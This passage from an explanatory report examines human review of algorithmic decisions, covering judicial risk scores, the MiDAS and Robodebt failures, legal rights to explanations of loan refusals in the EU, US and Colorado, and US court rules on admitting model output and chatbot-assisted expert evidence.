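The people and their incentives also differed. Participants in the apartment experiments earned a flat fee of $1 to $2.50. The Joint Research Centre recruited professionals, but none of them had months of training on the model or feedback on past decisions, and their pay depended on tasks that only loosely resembled lending. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the fuller report, states that the researchers excluded about a third of the people who started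 the survey because they failed questions that checked whether they understood it.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less from AI than other people did, so trained staff might do better than these participants. But trained staff could also do worse. After reviewing 10,000 files and finding almost all of them correct, they may check less carefully, and a 30-minute experiment can't reproduce that experience. Field studies are better evidence about experienced staff, though researchers have less control over what else changes. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies compare the fairness of hiring decisions made by people, by AI and by people with AI.

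### Judges who use risk scores

In the early 2000s, courts in Virginia began using a score that predicted whether people convicted of nonviolent felonies would reoffend. It recommended alternatives to prison or jail for those with low scores, but judges made the final decision. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that defendants just below the cut-off were six percentage points less likely to be locked up than otherwise similar defendants just above it, and that their sentences were about 23% shorter.

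The score influenced judges, but they followed fewer than half of its recommendations against incarceration. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the score less over time.

One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who tend to have high scores. After the courts adopted the score, the chance of incarceration for young defendants rose by four percentage points relative to older ones. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. Many judges consider young people less to blame for their crimes, so a judge who overrode a high score may have agreed with the prediction and still thought prison was wrong.

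Whether a judge's override of the risk score is an error depends on whether the standard is preventing crime or giving a just sentence. In the published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that if judges had strictly followed the score, incarceration would have fallen overall but young people's sentences would have been longer. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the score had most influence, partly because judges used their discretion more harshly towards black defendants than white defendants with the same score.

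Bail decisions are a clearer test, because US judges are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. For most, the overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did at least as well as the algorithm. If loan officers vary as much, planted cases could help the lender identify its best reviewers and learn what they do differently.

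The way software presents its output can also change decisions. Kentucky judges could already see a defendant's risk score when, in June 2011, the state began recommending that they not demand money bail (a payment in return for release) if the score was low or moderate. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*, judges saw the recommendation for a defendant with 13 points, which counted as moderate, but not for one with 14, which counted as high.

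*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared cases on each side of that line before and after the change. The recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, even though the score was calculated the same way. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation gets less of the blame if the defendant reoffends. A lender should therefore expect its reviewers to uphold more refusals if their screen displays "refuse" instead of "34%", and should test both versions.

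Judges' own interests can instead lead them to follow the algorithm more often. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed more of the algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal afterwards. Misconduct by released defendants changed little, so the extra agreement with the algorithm did not noticeably improve the judges' decisions.

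### MiDAS and Robodebt

Two public systems show what can happen when review is missing or nominal. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency started using software called MiDAS to look for benefit fraud. It compared claimants' records with information from employers, sent questionnaires about discrepancies, and could find someone guilty of fraud without a staff member looking at the case. Those found guilty had to repay their benefits and faced penalties of up to four times the amount.

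The agency later reviewed the findings made up to August 2015. Of the 40,195 that the software had made alone, 85% were wrong. People had taken some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong.

Human involvement may have prevented many false accusations, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases. No agency could defend a rate of 44% either. A reviewer who sees only the discrepancy and an unanswered questionnaire has little basis for deciding whether someone lied.

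Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, compared the income that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with their annual tax records. Where the two didn't match, it often spread the annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income while claiming benefits for the next six months. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income and to owe a debt.

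Before the scheme, staff investigated such discrepancies and could ask employers for pay records. Robodebt removed most of this work and left people to disprove the debts themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The government conceded in 2019 that a debt calculated by averaging alone was unlawful. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them.

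Officials could have exposed the flaw with a single planted case. If they had entered the records of a seasonal worker who owed nothing, the system would have produced a debt. But a test has an effect only if someone with authority acts on the result, and a government that wants the money may be reluctant to accept it.

### Green's critique of oversight rules

Human review is becoming the default safeguard in US rules for public-sector AI, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). Green objects to this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021; final version 2022). Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argues that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them.

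Green's second and more serious claim is that if a law allows a flawed algorithm as long as a person reviews its output, the review makes the algorithm look legitimate without fixing it. An agency can then adopt a system that it could not have defended without the review, and blame the official who approved the output when something goes wrong.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. The EU AI Act, by contrast, sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

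One reply is that review works in some cases even when average results are poor. Despite the losses they found, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend looking for better ways to combine people and AI, such as giving each the parts of a task it does best. For example, a lender could let the network calculate risk and ask officers to confirm that each input belongs to the right person. The officers would then be using information that the network doesn't have.

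The apartment experiments also support having people record their own judgment first and warning them about unusual cases, and both changes are easy to make. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clear guidance on when to override, data for reviewers on their own performance and biases, and continuous monitoring of the final decisions. The professionals whom the Joint Research Centre interviewed also asked for guidance and feedback. The experiment did not test whether these measures work, so they are reasonable but unproven.

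Another reply is that removing people can be worse, as it was in Robodebt. This is a good argument against full automation, but not against Green's proposal that agencies prove their oversight works and abandon algorithms they can't justify. The evidence so far favours Green on the main point. An agency or lender that relies on reviewers to make a model acceptable should have to show that those reviewers catch its errors.

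The lender can do this before it makes the network's decisions final. It could have half of its officers see the score immediately and the other half record a judgment first, then give both groups the same planted cases. Suppose the first group corrects 40% of errors and wrongly reverses 5% of sound decisions, while the second corrects 55% and reverses 3%. If the network makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, 105 decisions would be wrong after the first group's review and 72 after the second's. If the second method takes ten minutes a file instead of six, preventing those 33 errors would require about two-thirds more reviewer time.

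## Explaining a decision to the person affected

The lender's reviewers may never discover that the missed payments in Applicant A's file belong to another customer. The applicant would recognise the mistake at once, but only if the lender explained that it had refused the loan because of missed payments. A right to reasons therefore lets the person affected, who knows their own case better than any auditor does, help check the model.

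Applicants' complaints can also reveal a fault that no single applicant could identify. Suppose the lender refuses 3,600 applications a month, and in 72 of them (2%) the credit bureau has confused two customers. If a quarter of those applicants object, the lender gets 18 complaints about the same input and has good reason to check how the bureau matches names. If the lender's notices gave only a score, people might complain just as often, but the lender couldn't tell from their complaints that the bureau was the likely source.

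An adequate explanation of a loan refusal tells the applicant which of their data the lender used, which facts counted most, how those facts led to the refusal, and how to get a mistake corrected. It must also accurately describe how the model produced the decision. Applicants can check the facts about themselves, but they usually can't check whether the description of the model is accurate, so a regulator or court may have to do so.

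### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The leading interpretation of that phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025).

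The company had told CK that it weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. The information it sent even suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate in 2019, but the company gave her no further information, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

CK went back to court, where an expert proposed that the company disclose her data, its formula, the value it had given each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after CK's. She could then have checked whether the company had treated her consistently.

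The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the company had used. A company must provide this even if its model is complicated. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a national court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different data would have changed the result.

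The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that the right to an explanation exists because people can't effectively contest an automated decision, as the GDPR allows, without understanding the reasons for it. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), expresses the test in those terms. A lender shouldn't send its three-input formula alone, but it could attach the formula to a plain explanation, and some applicants would find it useful.

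The words "actually applied" matter most for opaque models. If the lender's network used an applicant's distance from a branch but the explanation software omitted it, the lender has not explained the procedure it actually applied. The judgment does not specify how to test for such omissions, but a regulator could use the changed-input test described earlier.

Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this objection must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the expert's list of scores. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that a national law cannot decide such cases in advance.

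An authority can therefore compare a secret formula with the company's explanation without showing the applicant the formula. But the applicant then depends on the authority having enough time and skill to do this. CK's dispute over a contract worth €10 a month was still unresolved more than five years after she first won in court.

### Article 86 and the other EU rights

CK's right to an explanation covers decisions based solely on automated processing. After *SCHUFA*, these can include a score that a lender draws on strongly. If a loan officer genuinely reviewed A's file, A may need to rely on another rule. The Consumer Credit Directive gives a right to an explanation even when the decision was not fully automated, but that right has applied only since 20 November 2026, so it does not cover a refusal in March.

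Article 86 of the AI Act fills some of the remaining gaps by requiring deployers to give people affected by certain decisions "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A job applicant could use this right even if a recruiter carefully considered the model's score before rejecting them.

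The article has several limits:

- It excludes systems used in critical infrastructure, and EU or national law can create further exceptions.
- It does not cover a system that qualifies for one of the exemptions from high-risk status.
- It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will probably add little for loan applicants.
- It sets no deadline for a reply, and it does not mention the logic of the model.

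A deployer might argue that it only has to describe the score as one of four factors and list the other three. Courts have not yet decided whether that would be "meaningful". Article 86 also depends on the definition of a high-risk system. The Digital Omnibus postponed that definition along with the duties, so people probably can't use Article 86 before 2 December 2027.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

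The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, has for decades required US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The lender must include its reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It must give the principal reasons, and they must be specific. Regulation B expressly rejects two vague answers: that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards, and that the applicant's score was too low.

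The reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", a requirement quoted in *Circular 2023-03* (2023) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B. CDIA, a trade association for credit bureaus and similar companies, quotes another passage from the regulation's official commentary, which requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons even if an applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. If a lender's model rejected an applicant largely because of their distance from a branch, the lender would have to say so.

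Lenders have some choice in how they identify the principal reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable comparisons, with the average of all applicants or with the average of those who only just passed. Suppose the average applicant matches the reference applicant used earlier, while those who only just passed average a debt-to-income percentage of 44, one missed payment and four years in the job.

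| Factor | A's extra log-odds compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Debt-to-income percentage | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Years in job | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Missed payments rank first in both comparisons, but debt looks like a substantial reason in the first and almost irrelevant in the second. This is another reason for a lender to commit to one method in advance.

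The commentary does not require lenders to explain how a factor counted against someone. A lender can write "length of employment" without saying that it was too short. A US notice can therefore be less informative than the explanation the EU's Court of Justice requires. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the bureau and tell the person that they have a right to get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it.

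The CFPB applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their models are so complex that they have trouble identifying those reasons. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements* (2023) reported that, under the second circular, lenders could not rely on the checklist of common reasons in the agency's sample forms if those reasons did not accurately identify their own. For example, a lender that refused an applicant because of distance from a branch could not just tick the most similar reason on the sample form, which has no box for distance.

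The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The Act and Regulation B still require specific and accurate reasons, and applicants can still sue lenders under the Act. But lenders no longer have an official statement that a model's complexity does not excuse them from giving those reasons, and some may take the withdrawal as a sign that the agency will not enforce the requirement.

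### Colorado's new law

Colorado also requires explanations for decisions outside credit. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), signed on 14 May 2026, replaced a broader AI law from 2024 that had never taken effect. The new law covers decisions from 1 January 2027 in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. If a system's output materially influences a refusal, the deployer has 30 days to send the person affected a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it.

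The person can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of the data it used. They can also correct wrong data and get a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law does not require anyone to correct a score or prediction. Applicant A could have the two missed payments removed but could not insist on a different default probability. Applicant A would need the human review to get the decision reconsidered.

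A lender that already sends a federal credit notice does not have to send a separate Colorado notice if the federal one also meets Colorado's requirements. A deployer may withhold trade secrets, but it must tell the person that it is withholding them.

The state's attorney general has to adopt detailed rules before the law applies. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require specific principal reasons and, if a score contributed to the refusal, the score itself. A deployer that cannot accurately explain why its system influenced a refusal would break the law, which is a much stronger reason to choose an understandable model than anything in the CFPB's circulars.

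The department issued a revised draft on 6 October. The draft would presume that an output influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the output and the decision matched it, unless the deployer has evidence to the contrary. A lender could not avoid explaining its decision merely because an officer had confirmed the model's refusal.

Colorado's attorney general does not appear to have published final rules by early December. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave its starting date as 1 January. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they cover only decisions made without real human involvement, but they give people access to the output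 and the parameters that produced it.

Enforcement may be the weakest part of Colorado's law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 the office must usually give a business 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. For the first budget year, the legislature provided $46,190, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That person will depend heavily on complaints from people who have read their notices and found something wrong.

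### Three notices for Applicant A

Suppose the lender refuses A in January 2027, when the Consumer Credit Directive and Colorado's law both apply. It could send any of these:

1. "We have refused your application. Our model estimated a 34% risk that you would not repay, and our limit is 20%."
2. "We have refused your application. The main reason was two missed payments on your credit record. Your debt-to-income ratio of 45% and your one year in your current job also counted against you."
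3. "We have refused your application. We would have approved it if you had been in your current job for nine years."

All three are true of the model, but they are not equally useful.

| Notice | EU rules | US credit rules | Could A find the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare score | Inadequate | Inadequate | No |
| Main reasons | Probably adequate with a sentence on how the score led to the refusal | Adequate | Yes |
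| Counterfactual | Possibly adequate, but doubtful with only this example | Inadequate | No |

Giving A only the score fails under EU law because A can't tell which personal data the lender used. It is also one of the explanations that Regulation B explicitly rejects. Colorado's first draft would require the lender to disclose the 34% along with the reasons and the data behind it.

The second notice gives specific reasons in the right order. In the EU, the lender should add that a model combined these facts into an estimate of risk, and that the lender refuses anyone whose estimate is above 20%. In Colorado, it would also have to describe the model's role and explain how to get more information, correct the data and request a human review.

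The third notice is accurate, but it hides a mistake because A would not learn from it that the record shows missed payments. If the lender had written "if your record had shown no missed payments", A would have found the mistake immediately. The notice fails in the US because it leaves out the principal reason. The EU's Court of Justice referred to variation in the data that the model took into account, so a national court might well expect the lender to cover more than one conveniently chosen input.

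A better notice would combine all three:

> We have refused your application because our model estimated a 34% risk that you would not repay, which is above our limit of 20%. The main reason was two missed payments on an account ending 4471, reported by Northgate Credit Bureau. Your debt-to-income ratio of 45% and your one year in your current job also counted against you. Without the missed payments, we would have approved the loan. If any of this is wrong, please call Maria Keller, who can change the decision.

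The account number matters more than the percentages because it lets A see that the record is wrong. A has never had an account ending 4471. Without the number, A might have assumed that the record was right, since many people have missed a payment at some time.

### The Houston teachers

A person may be unable to check a result even when the explanation is clear. The Houston school district in Texas rated many teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system that estimated how much each teacher had raised pupils' test scores. The district could dismiss teachers for low EVAAS scores. SAS, the software company that owned the system, kept its source code and other details secret.

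The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the district asked a federal court to end the case without a trial. The US Constitution forbids a public employer from taking away a protected job without due process, which includes a fair chance to challenge the grounds. The judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to continue because they had no meaningful way to make sure that their scores were correct. They had general information about the method but could not recalculate their scores.

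The district accepted that mistakes could happen but had told teachers it would not promptly correct them, because changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district and might change everyone else's score. The judge was troubled by the cost argument, and even more by how fragile the system was.

The judge did not order SAS to reveal its secrets, but reasoned that a public body should stop using a secret algorithm for such decisions if it is incompatible with due process. The EU's Court of Justice instead has an authority examine the secret on the person's behalf.

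The judge rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims, including one that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for decisions. The two sides settled later that year, before any court decided whether the district had violated due process, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers because of scores they could not verify. The constitutional argument would not help A against a private lender, but a person who lost public benefits because of a secret score could make a similar argument.

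### Whether people use explanations

People can find mistakes in their own data if someone shows it to them. In a study that the US Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012, 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports with expert help. About 26% identified at least one error that might affect their credit. After disputes, 13% saw their credit score change, and about 5% moved into a better risk category. Applicants who read a refusal letter alone would probably find fewer errors.

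Many people with good grounds never object, even when they receive reasons. The health policy organisation KFF examined Medicare Advantage, privately run health insurance mainly for older Americans, whose insurers must explain why they refuse to approve a treatment. In 2023, patients and doctors appealed about 12% of these refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed about 82% of those appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 82% rate can't be applied to all refusals, but some of the refusals that nobody appealed were probably wrong too.

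Experiments on algorithmic decisions have often measured how fair people think a process is, and less often whether they find errors in it. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues showed 267 people a loan scenario. Explanations improved participants' opinion of the information they received, and a chance to contest the decision improved their opinion of the procedure. A lender could improve both opinions without correcting any errors in its decisions.

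The lender could run a better experiment by recruiting volunteers, putting a false fact into a copy of each person's file, and sending each person one of the three notices. It could then compare the share of people who noticed the false fact with each notice to see which notice works best, and measure the share who then got it corrected to see whether the complaints procedure works.

### Gaming, cost and false reassurance

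Businesses worry that explanations will help people manipulate a model. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that people could use disclosed scores to reverse-engineer a model. This is true for a simple model. The lender's formula contains four unknown numbers, so anyone who knew the inputs and exact scores of four suitably different applicants could work out the formula with school algebra. Four such scores would reveal almost nothing about a network with 400 inputs.

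Explaining a decision can do harm, depending on how people use what they learn. An applicant who pays off debts to get a loan becomes a safer borrower. Falsely claiming nine years in the same job doesn't make an applicant safer, but the lender can check the claim by asking for a letter from the employer. The risk is more serious in fraud detection, because a thief who knows which payments look suspicious will make different ones. Colorado's law makes exceptions for fraud prevention, and in the EU a company can ask an authority to keep such details from the applicant.

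The Chamber's other main complaint is cost. The revised Colorado draft would require deployers to name every source of personal data, including sources further up the supply chain. Crenshaw calls this infeasible for companies with many vendors and would let them disclose categories such as "consumer reporting agencies" instead. The Chamber also wants at least 12 months to prepare after the final rules appear. Consumer groups, including EPIC, want stronger rules.

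A category would be useless to A, who needs to know which bureau made the mistake. In *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment on the same rules, Kerry Thornhill argues that people need to be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. But the Chamber's concern about remote sources is reasonable, because a lender may not know where a credit bureau got each item. The Chamber's fallback proposal, to name only the source that supplied the data directly, would be enough for A, who could ask the bureau about the rest.

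Producing the notices need not take long. A lender that keeps the minimum record described earlier already has every fact in the combined notice, and software can fill in a template. If an officer spends one minute checking each of the day's 180 refusals, the work takes three hours. A lender with an opaque model also has to work out the reasons for each refusal, but it took on that extra work when it chose the model.

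The risk that an explanation will falsely reassure people is harder to address. Bansal, Wu and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was right. Their participants were using the system's advice to make decisions, but a loan applicant who receives a confident, plausible reason may be just as ready to accept it. A single notice also can't show an applicant that the lender approves similar people from another neighbourhood.

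The lender can at least have someone outside the lending team run the changed-input test on 100 notices a month. If the lender wrote in a notice that it would have approved the loan without the missed payments, but the model still rejects the application after the tester removes them, the lender owes that applicant a corrected explanation and should check its other notices for the same error.

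## Putting a model's output before a court

If the lender refuses to reconsider, Applicant A may sue, and one side may want to use the model's score as evidence. What the court needs to know about the model depends on what that side wants to prove. If the lender offers the 34% score only to explain why it refused the loan, it has to show that its model produced that score, which a good record will do, but not that the score was right. If the lender offers the score to prove that A was likely to default, the court also has to consider whether the model's estimates are reliable.

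In a US jury trial, the judge decides whether the jury may see a piece of evidence, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. A judge who admits a model's output is therefore not endorsing it, but jurors may find it hard to ignore a precise number from a computer.

### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Estimating someone's risk of default takes expertise, so Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies when a witness gives an opinion on it in federal court. The party offering the opinion has to persuade the judge that it more likely than not meets four requirements. The table shows how they apply to an expert who relies on the lender's neural network.

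| Requirement | What the lender would need to show |
|---|---|
| (a) The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury | A's risk of default matters to the dispute, and people could not estimate it well unaided |
| (b) The opinion rests on sufficient facts or data | A's inputs are correct and complete |
| (c) It is the product of reliable principles and methods | The network predicts defaults accurately on loans it was not trained on |
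| (d) It reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case | The lender used the right version on the kind of loan it was built for, and the expert claims no more than the score supports |

A's case would fail at (b), however good the network is, because the missed payments in the file belong to another customer.

For the third requirement, judges often use a list of factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects:

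- whether anyone can test the method, and whether they have
- whether other experts have reviewed it and a journal has published it
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards for using it
- whether experts in the field generally accept it

The list is flexible, so a method can fail one factor and still be admissible. The lender's network is private, and no journal has reviewed it. But if the lender's validators tested it on several thousand past loans, their report would contain its error rate and a description of its limits, which is better evidence than many human experts can offer about their own judgment.

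### Experts who relied on tools they could not explain

In *Jackson v. NuVasive* (2025), an expert used two commercial tools to calculate damages involving eight patents. One tool gave each patent an "impact" score, but the expert could not explain how it calculated the score. The federal court in Delaware found his use of that tool unreliable, according to an article reproduced in the May papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules.

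The expert understood the other tool better, but the court rejected his use of it too. He had given its input factors equal weight without showing how they related to a patent's value. One factor was the number of inventors listed on the patent, which the court considered a dubious sign of value. An expert therefore has to describe a tool's arithmetic and also show that it measures what the court wants to know.

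*Matter of Weber* (2024) was a dispute in a New York state court over the management of a trust. An expert had checked his damages calculation with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, but he couldn't recall his prompt, identify Copilot's sources or explain how it worked. The court then asked Copilot the same investment question on three of its own computers and got three different answers, ranging from about $948,000 to $951,000.

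The difference is only about 0.3% and might not have changed the outcome. But the growth of an investment at known historical prices has one right answer, and a spreadsheet would produce it every time. The court found no evidence that Copilot was reliable, either in general or for this task. It had also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and Copilot replied that experts should verify them. That advice is sensible, but a chatbot's answer about its own reliability can't replace a measured error rate.

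Courts do not always exclude an expert who consults a chatbot. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), an engineer concluded that a log-splitting tool had a defective design, and then asked ChatGPT to confirm his view. The judge allowed his testimony because it rested on decades of experience and his own analysis. A judge can ask whether an expert's opinion would still have a sound basis without the chatbot's answer.

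Even if the judge allows an expert to testify, the other side can use the expert's reliance on a chatbot against them. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert used ChatGPT to help create his report.

### When nobody testifies as an expert

A party can sometimes avoid Rule 702 by presenting a model's output without an expert, for example through a technician who typed in a question and printed the answer. The party has to authenticate the output, which means showing that it is what the party claims it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), it can do this with evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it produces an accurate result. Rule 902(13) often lets a written certificate replace the witness.

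Rule 901 is easier to satisfy than Rule 702 because the judge need only find that a reasonable jury could consider the evidence authentic, whereas Rule 702 requires the judge to be personally persuaded that the method is probably reliable. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a program is accurate but accepts that reasonable jurors could disagree. The judge would have to exclude the program's conclusion if an expert relied on it, but it could pass the authentication test if a technician presented it. A party could therefore be better off without an expert, although other rules might still keep the conclusion out, such as the one that stops ordinary witnesses from giving expert opinions.

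*United States v. Gafford* (2025) shows how little evidence authentication can require. A woman whose mail was going missing mailed an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her brother, and it arrived. She then mailed it to her own home and tracked it to Gafford's address. Gafford was convicted of delaying and embezzling mail, and argued on appeal that the woman could not explain how the device worked. The appeals court held that her testimony was enough under Rule 901(b)(9).

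Daniel Capra, a law professor who drafts rules for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, comments that her evidence was sufficient only because the standard is so low. One successful test proves very little, since a device that failed 90% of the time would still pass it one time in ten. But the result seems reasonable for a familiar consumer product whose reported location anyone can check. A court's acceptance of one successful test would be much more worrying for a program that identifies suspects.

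In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a judge applied the authentication rules more strictly. Prosecutors in a drug-trafficking case offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted from Sky ECC, an encrypted messaging service. Defence experts said that AI had probably helped create the spreadsheets and that the data had been modified several times. The prosecutors had only a certificate stating in general terms that the files came from an electronic storage medium. The judge ruled the spreadsheets inadmissible without further evidence of their accuracy, such as testimony from someone with personal knowledge.

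Capra thinks the judge may have treated a question about reliability as one about authenticity, because no rule requires all evidence to be reliable. The defendant benefited from this, but another judge could have followed *Gafford* and admitted the spreadsheets.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin believes that US evidence rules are mostly adequate for AI but agrees that they leave a gap when the witness is not an expert. In his example, reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

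### The attempt to close the gap

In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. It covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert but that would be subject to Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. The evidence would have to meet the same four requirements as an expert's opinion. The proposal exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

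The committee's summary covers 59 comments. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and some feared that it would cover emails and dashcam videos. Capra replied that the rule covered only output equivalent to an expert's opinion, and that a dashcam video contains no opinion. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, gave a more useful example. Software that copies a phone's contents may not need an expert, but if an AI tool then infers the owner's main associates, a court should examine the inference.

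Others said the rule was premature. One witness searched for cases in which someone offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert, and found none (U.S. Courts, 2026). But the American Civil Liberties Union wrote that police officers often testify about the output of investigative tools they do not understand. Both may be right, because many of those tools do not use generative AI.

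WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) called the rule's goals laudable but raised a third objection, arguing that its text would let in more unreliable testimony. Capra considers this a misunderstanding because the rule would add a test that parties can currently avoid. But the critics had a point about the wording, since the text described how to admit a machine's opinion without an expert, and only the accompanying note warned that this would be difficult.

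The committee revised the proposal at its meeting on 7 May 2026, and *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the new version. The revised rule refers to "artificial intelligence", drops the exception for simple instruments and requires a party to give its opponent reasonable notice. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances" a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The rule would not apply to facts that a court can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps.

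The draft note to the rule also covers models that nobody can explain. A judge should usually find that the party has not shown such a model to be reliable. The party can overcome that finding if an expert shows how the model was trained and validation studies establish a low error rate.

Ordinary training is enough to make a neural network hard to explain, so the note is misleading when it attributes the problem to machines that have "developed the ability to program itself". Because nearly all large neural networks are hard to explain, most parties would in practice need the exception for well-tested models.

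The committee decided not to publish the revised rule for comment before hearing from technologists and lawyers in the autumn. It reported this decision to its parent body, the Standing Committee, for a meeting on 3 and 4 June. The Justice Department, which would rather have no Rule 707, supported the delay. Owens told the committee that defenders were already seeing this kind of evidence in their cases.

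According to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026), the committee was due to meet in Boston on 15 October. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* urged it to discuss whether a party can properly test an opponent's AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. The revised note partly addresses this by stating that judges should consider warning jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong.

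The committee appears not to have revived the rule by early December. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The Standing Committee next meets on 5 January 2027. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. A lender that expects to rely on its model in court should still prepare to meet Rule 702, because a cautious judge may ask for the same evidence even without the new rule.

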